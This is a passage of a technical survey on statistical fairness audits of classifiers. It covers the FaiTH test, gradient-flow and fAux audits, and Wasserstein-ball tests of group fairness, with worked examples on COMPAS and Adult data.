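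The networks in these fairness studies are small compared with those in general verification. The 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although its easiest properties allowed only one pixel to change. None of the competition's 30 benchmarks concerned fairness. One obstacle was the standard file format. Comparing two people involves two runs of the same network, and the format could not describe such properties until a new version was released in 2026.

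## Statistical tests of a finished model

A proof about a network requires access to its weights, and the resulting bound is often too loose to be useful. An auditor who can accept a small, known risk of a wrong verdict can test the model on a sample of people instead. Such tests reuse the adversary from training. The auditor measures how far the adversary can raise the finished model's loss, then works out whether chance could explain a rise that large.

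### The largest rise in loss

Xue and colleagues call their measure the Fair Transport Hypothesis (FaiTH) statistic. It is the largest increase in average loss that an adversary can cause by moving the audit data within the fair Wasserstein ball. They assume a finite list of profiles, each a combination of features and a label. Let f_i be the share of the sample with profile i, and ℓ_i the model's loss on that profile. The statistic is then the optimal value of a linear programme:

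maximise Σ Π(i, j) · (ℓ_j − ℓ_i)

subject to Σ_j Π(i, j) = f_i for every i, and Σ c(i, j) · Π(i, j) ≤ ε

Here Π(i, j) ≥ 0 is the share of people the adversary moves from profile i to profile j, and c(i, j) is the squared fair distance. The adversary may not change anyone's label.

Suppose the correct label for everyone in an audit sample is "hire". Model A rejects only applicants called Lakisha who have no degree, while model B rejects everyone without a degree.

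| Profile | Share of sample | Loss, model A | Loss, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily, degree | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lakisha, degree | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Emily, no degree | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Lakisha, no degree | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

Changing a name has a transport cost of 0, removing a degree has a transport cost of 1, and the average cost can be at most ε = 0.05. Against model A, the adversary renames every Emily without a degree, which adds 0.2 to the loss. It then removes the degree from 5% of the sample, which brings the total increase to 0.25. Renaming does not change model B's loss, so its statistic is 0.05, all from removing degrees. This is above zero even though model B ignores names, so the auditor has to set a tolerance δ above zero.

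The null hypothesis is that the statistic for the whole population is at most the tolerance δ. The auditor computes a lower confidence limit, a number that exceeds the population value in at most 5% of large samples, and rejects the null hypothesis if this limit is above δ. A model within the tolerance then fails the test at most 5% of the time. As the sample grows, the chance of detecting a model outside the tolerance approaches 100%.

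### When resampling fails

The lower limit depends on how much the statistic varies between samples. For an ordinary average, this variation is close to normal in large samples. The FaiTH statistic may vary differently because it can have a kink. Suppose the adversary can cause errors for 20% of the population, at a transport cost of 1 per person, and cannot raise anyone else's loss. If the budget ε is 0.2, the statistic is min(q, 0.2), where q is the share of such people in the sample. The statistic equals the true value of 0.2 when q is above 0.2, because the budget runs out, and is too low when q is below 0.2. Its error is therefore zero in about half of all samples and negative in the rest, so its distribution is far from normal.

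At this kink, every multiplier λ between 0 and 1 solves the dual problem. Xue and colleagues prove that the limiting distribution is normal when the dual solution is unique, which they consider the usual case.

The bootstrap is the standard way to estimate sampling variation. The auditor treats the sample as the population, draws many new samples of the same size from it with replacement, and recomputes the statistic each time. Near a kink, this can fail however large the sample is. With 10,000 people, q typically differs from 0.2 by about 0.004. If q is 0.204, it falls below 0.2 in only about 16% of the resamples, although it does so in about half of all real samples.

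Xue and colleagues use two replacements. The first draws smaller resamples. With 100 people in each, the share varies by about 0.04, ten times the original error of 0.004, so the resamples fall on either side of the kink almost equally often. The auditor then rescales the variation to the full sample size. The second, the numerical bootstrap, adds random noise to the observed shares f_i and measures how the statistic changes. The noise must be larger than the sampling error but shrink towards zero as the sample grows.

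### An audit of recidivism predictions

Xue and colleagues audited a logistic regression that they had trained themselves on 70% of the COMPAS data, keeping the other 30% for the audit. They repeated this with 50 random splits. They say that their tests reveal bias in COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, but they did not audit that tool.

Their metric puts two people at distance zero if they differ only in race or gender, and infinitely far apart otherwise. The loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. The FaiTH statistic is then the share of people whom the model classifies correctly but would misclassify if their race, gender or both were different. They set the tolerance at 0.0365, the midpoint of several estimates of the share of US prisoners who are innocent. This gives the number a meaning, but the rate of wrongful imprisonment has no direct connection to how often a prediction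 depends on race.

| Model | FaiTH statistic | 95% interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.06 | 0.05 to 0.07 | 67% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.18 | 0.16 to 0.20 | 65% |
| Reweighting | 0.15 | 0.13 to 0.17 | 66% |
| Learned fair representations | 0.07 | 0.06 to 0.08 | 66% |
| Logistic regression with a chosen penalty | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 66% |

The ordinary model fails because its average lower limit of 0.05 is above the tolerance. The next three methods, which aim at group fairness, narrow the gaps between groups but make the FaiTH statistic worse, two of them by a wide margin. For instance, the reweighted model has a large coefficient for race, which helps equalise outcomes between groups but makes individual predictions depend on race.

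For the last row, Xue and colleagues trained logistic regressions with penalties of different strengths, discarded those that failed the test on validation data, and kept the most accurate of the rest. In their worked example, the chosen model uses race but not gender. It passes because few of its predictions change with race, so a model can meet the tolerance while explicitly using a sensitive attribute.

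The adversary's moves also show which people the model treats differently by race or gender. In one split, the model correctly predicted that 31 Black men and 19 white men over 45 would reoffend, but it would have predicted that women with the same records would not. Among people who did not reoffend, the model would have misclassified some young white people and Black women if they had been Black men. It treated people between 25 and 45, and those with one to three prior crimes, the same regardless of race or gender.

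The special bootstraps were unnecessary for this audit because every move either uses none of the budget or is forbidden. The budget therefore has no effect, and the statistic is a simple proportion without a kink. For about 1,850 people, roughly 30% of the dataset, the standard formula for a proportion gives 0.06 ± 0.01, the same interval as in the table.

Passing the test is weak evidence of fairness when the sample is small. If the statistic is 0.06 in a sample of 100 people, the lower limit is about 0.02 and the model passes. With the same statistic in a sample of 1,850 people, the lower limit is 0.05 and the model fails. An auditor who wants positive evidence of fairness should check that the upper limit is below the tolerance, as it is on average for the penalised model.

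### Following the gradient to a worse-treated person

A list of profiles quickly becomes unmanageable. Twenty yes-or-no features already give about a million profiles and a trillion possible moves, and a continuous feature such as an embedding has no finite list at all. *Statistical inference for individual fairness* proposes a test for such data. From each person x₀ with label y₀, the auditor follows a path X(t) that always moves in the direction of steepest increase:

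dX/dt = ∇[ℓ(h(X), y₀) − λ d_x(X, x₀)²], starting from X(0) = x₀

The multiplier λ is fixed, and the auditor chooses the time T at which the path ends. In practice, a computer follows the path in many small steps. The endpoint Φ(x₀, y₀) approximates the worst point, which is where the unfair map would send the person.

The test's definition includes the endpoint of the path, so the statistical guarantee applies to what the auditor measures even if the path stops short of the worst point. However, the test can miss unfairness that the path does not reach.

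The choice of T matters most along sensitive directions. Suppose the loss is 0.1·s + r, where s is a sensitive feature that can change freely and r is a relevant one, and let λ = 5. In the solution, r rises towards a limit 0.1 above its starting value and has covered over 99% of that distance by t = 0.5. But s moves at a constant speed of 0.1, so it has shifted by only 0.05 at t = 0.5 and doesn't shift by 1 until t = 10. A test with a small T can therefore miss a model's reliance on s.

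The test compares each person's loss at the end of the path with their loss at the start:

H₀: E[ℓ(h(Φ(x, y)), y) / ℓ(h(x), y)] ≤ δ

H₁: E[ℓ(h(Φ(x, y)), y) / ℓ(h(x), y)] > δ

Let S and V be the mean and standard deviation of the ratios in a sample of n people. The auditor rejects H₀ if the lower limit S − 1.645 · V/√n is above the tolerance δ. If the ratios have finite variance and the audit data were not used to train the model, the normal approximation holds for large samples because S is an average, so no bootstrap is needed. The false alarm rate is then at most about 5% for any T. With S = 1.5, V = 2 and δ = 1.25, the lower limit is 1.34 for 400 people and 1.17 for 100, so the auditor rejects H₀ only with the larger sample.

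The tolerance of 1.25 comes from the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The researchers take the reciprocal of 80%, which allows the loss to rise by a quarter. The link is loose, since the rule compares selection rates between groups and the test averages loss ratios over individuals.

When the original loss is close to zero, even a small increase can also produce a large ratio. If a model's probability for the correct answer falls from 0.99 to 0.95, the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.05 and the ratio is about 5. If the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the ratio is only 2, although this change is far more likely to matter. A few very confident predictions can therefore dominate the average and inflate its variance. The test still controls false alarms, but it is less likely to detect unfairness.

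An alternative test divides the error rate after the moves by the error rate before them. This avoids dividing by tiny individual losses, but it is still stricter on accurate models. A model whose errors rise from 5% to 10% exceeds the tolerance with a ratio of 2, while one whose errors rise from 30% to 36% stays within it with a ratio of 1.2.

### Results on Adult, and errors in the metric

The researchers tested four classifiers on the Adult income data, ten times each. None used race or gender as an input. The fair metric ignored two directions, learned by predicting race and gender from the other features. The table shows the average lower limit for the loss ratio and the gender gap in error rates (the average difference in true and false positive rates).

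| Method | Balanced accuracy | Lower limit | Times rejected | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.7% | 3.68 | 10 of 10 | 0.151 |
| Projection | 82.5% | 1.66 | 9 of 10 | 0.147 |
| Reductions | 80.0% | 5.71 | 10 of 10 | 0.001 |
| SenSR | 76.5% | 1.02 | 0 of 10 | 0.074 |

Reductions, a method that trains under group fairness constraints, almost eliminates the gender gap but has the worst loss ratio. In the COMPAS audit by Xue and colleagues, Reductions also failed every time, although its ratio was slightly better than that of ordinary training. The version of the test based on error rates gave nearly the same results. SenSR's success is less surprising because its training used an adversary similar to the test's and a metric built in the same way.

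A model can rely on a sensitive feature and still pass the test. In a simulation with two features, the first was sensitive, so a fair logistic regression would give it a weight of zero. With the tolerance at 1.25, the test accepted weights up to about 1.5. At that weight, each one-unit increase in the sensitive feature multiplies the odds by about 4.5.

When the researchers rotated the metric's sensitive direction by 5 or 10 degrees, the test began to reject fair models that gave a large weight to the relevant feature. Their bound on the effect of errors in the metric grows exponentially with T. An auditor needs a long path to find unfairness, but over a long path a small error in the metric can also cause larger changes in features that should affect the decision.

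### What each test requires

The choice of test often depends on how much access the developer grants. Xue and colleagues' test needs only the model's predictions, so a regulator or journalist could run it through an ordinary interface. The gradient-flow test needs the model's gradients, which usually restricts it to people inside the company.

fAux, the audit by Castiglione and colleagues, also uses gradients but requires no fair metric. With g as its second network, which predicts the sensitive attribute, the auditor computes for each person

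(∇h · ∇g) / ‖∇g‖²

This estimates how fast the audited model's output h changes when the features change just enough to alter g's prediction. If ∇h = (0.3, 0.1) and ∇g = (0.5, 0), the result is 0.15/0.25 = 0.6. Such a change that raises g's predicted probability that a person is a woman by 0.1 raises h by about 0.06.

The formula is unstable where g is nearly flat. With ∇g = (0, 0.01), the result rises to 10, even though the features hardly reveal gender at that point. A second version scales both gradients to length 1, so it compares only their directions.

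| Test | Access to the model | Other requirements | Controls false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaiTH | Predictions | Fair metric, labels, finite list of profiles | Yes |
| Gradient flow | Gradients | Fair metric, labels | Yes |
| fAux | Gradients | Data with the sensitive attribute | No |

In Castiglione and colleagues' comparison, the scaled version of fAux beat the gradient-flow method, which is the audit based on the unfair map. The unscaled version did worse than gradient flow on three of the eight datasets. fAux also depends on an accurate second network, and it was sometimes no better than guessing when the sensitive attribute was only weakly linked to the label. The comparison did not measure how often the gradient-flow test is right about a whole model, and fAux has no rule for judging a whole model.

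### When the ball represents an uncertain population

Audits of group fairness also use Wasserstein balls, but for a different purpose. In *A Distributionally Robust Approach to Fair Classification*, Taskesen, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) calculate how large the gap in acceptance rates between qualified members of two groups could become if the population differed slightly from the audit data. They measure the distance between people with an ordinary norm on their features. In the simplest version, the adversary cannot change anyone's sensitive attribute or label.

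Suppose the audit data contain 80 qualified men and 20 qualified women, and the model accepts 48 of the men (60%) and 10 of the women (50%). Moving one accepted woman across the decision boundary widens the gap by 5 percentage points, while moving one rejected man across widens it by 1.25. If ε limits the average distance moved to 0.01, the distances for all 100 people can total at most 1. If four accepted women are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 from the boundary and every man is at least 0.2 from it, the adversary moves those four women and the gap grows from 10 to 30 points. A few people near the boundary can therefore have a large effect on the gap when their group is small.

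The calculation is quick once the auditor knows each person's distance to the boundary. A formula gives this distance for a linear model, but for a neural network the auditor has to search for the nearest boundary point. If the search misses that point, the auditor overestimates the distance and so underestimates the worst-case gap.

A related test asks how far the data must move before the model becomes fair. In the example, moving two rejected women at distances of 0.1 and 0.2 across the boundary would equalise the rates, at an average distance of 0.003. If even the cheapest such change is larger than chance can explain, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the model is fair. (Taskesen, Nguyen and colleagues sketch this test with the two hypotheses swapped, so that a large distance would count as evidence of fairness.)

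Taskesen, Blanchet and colleagues (2020), in *A Statistical Test for Probabilistic Fairness*, develop the full test for logistic regression. They compare the groups' average predicted probabilities instead of their acceptance rates, because a smooth quantity is easier to analyse. In simulations with a fair model and a 5% significance level, the test rejected the model 0.7% of the time with 100 people and 4.25% with 500. On COMPAS data, with race as the sensitive attribute, it rejected logistic regressions over a wide range of penalties and passed only heavily penalised models, which were less accurate. The result can change with the choice of distance, so they want to prohibit auditors from tuning it to get a favourable result. Si, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *Testing Group Fairness via Optimal Transport Projections*, extend the test to yes-or-no decisions, to any classifier and to more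 than two groups.

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, who built the causal method, later returned to the worst-case gap in *From Fragile to Certified* (2025). To show how unstable ordinary group metrics are, they trained one model per dataset, measured the gap on 10,000 random subsamples of 1,000 people, and found that it often varied widely. They propose reporting the largest gap within a Wasserstein ball instead. If the sample is large enough, this number is very likely to be at least as large as the true gap in the population.

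The theorem's conditions can be demanding. One is that the sample size exceeds α²/ε, where ε limits the average squared distance and α is a constant that depends on the number of parameters in the model, among other things. In an experiment on credit applications with 1,000 people and ε = 0.0001, this holds only if α is below about 0.32. The worst-case gap did usually exceed the true gap in that experiment, but the theorem may not explain why. The theorem also concerns the population that the sample came from, so a budget only just large enough to cover sampling error leaves no room for a later shift.

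The shares of each group and label stay fixed within the ball, so it excludes some shifts. Suppose half of men and half of women are qualified, and a model accepts 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified people in both groups. Both groups then have a 50% acceptance rate. If the qualified share of men rises to 70%, their acceptance rate rises to 62% while women's stays at 50%. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2022) allows such changes, using a different distance between distributions.

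The budget ε in these audits therefore allows for sampling error and population shift. In the tests for individual fairness, it instead limits moves between comparable people, and the confidence interval accounts for sampling error separately.

A model can accept men and women at equal rates and still fail an audit for individual fairness. For example, a screening model might infer gender from names and accept men with more than five years of experience and women with less. If half of each group qualifies under its rule, the acceptance rates are equal. The worst-case gap is also small if few applicants are close to the five-year line and the metric treats a change of name as a large distance. But changing each applicant's name to one associated with the other gender reverses every decision. A fair metric assigns that change zero distance, so if the model is right about 80% of applicants,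 its FaiTH statistic is 0.8.
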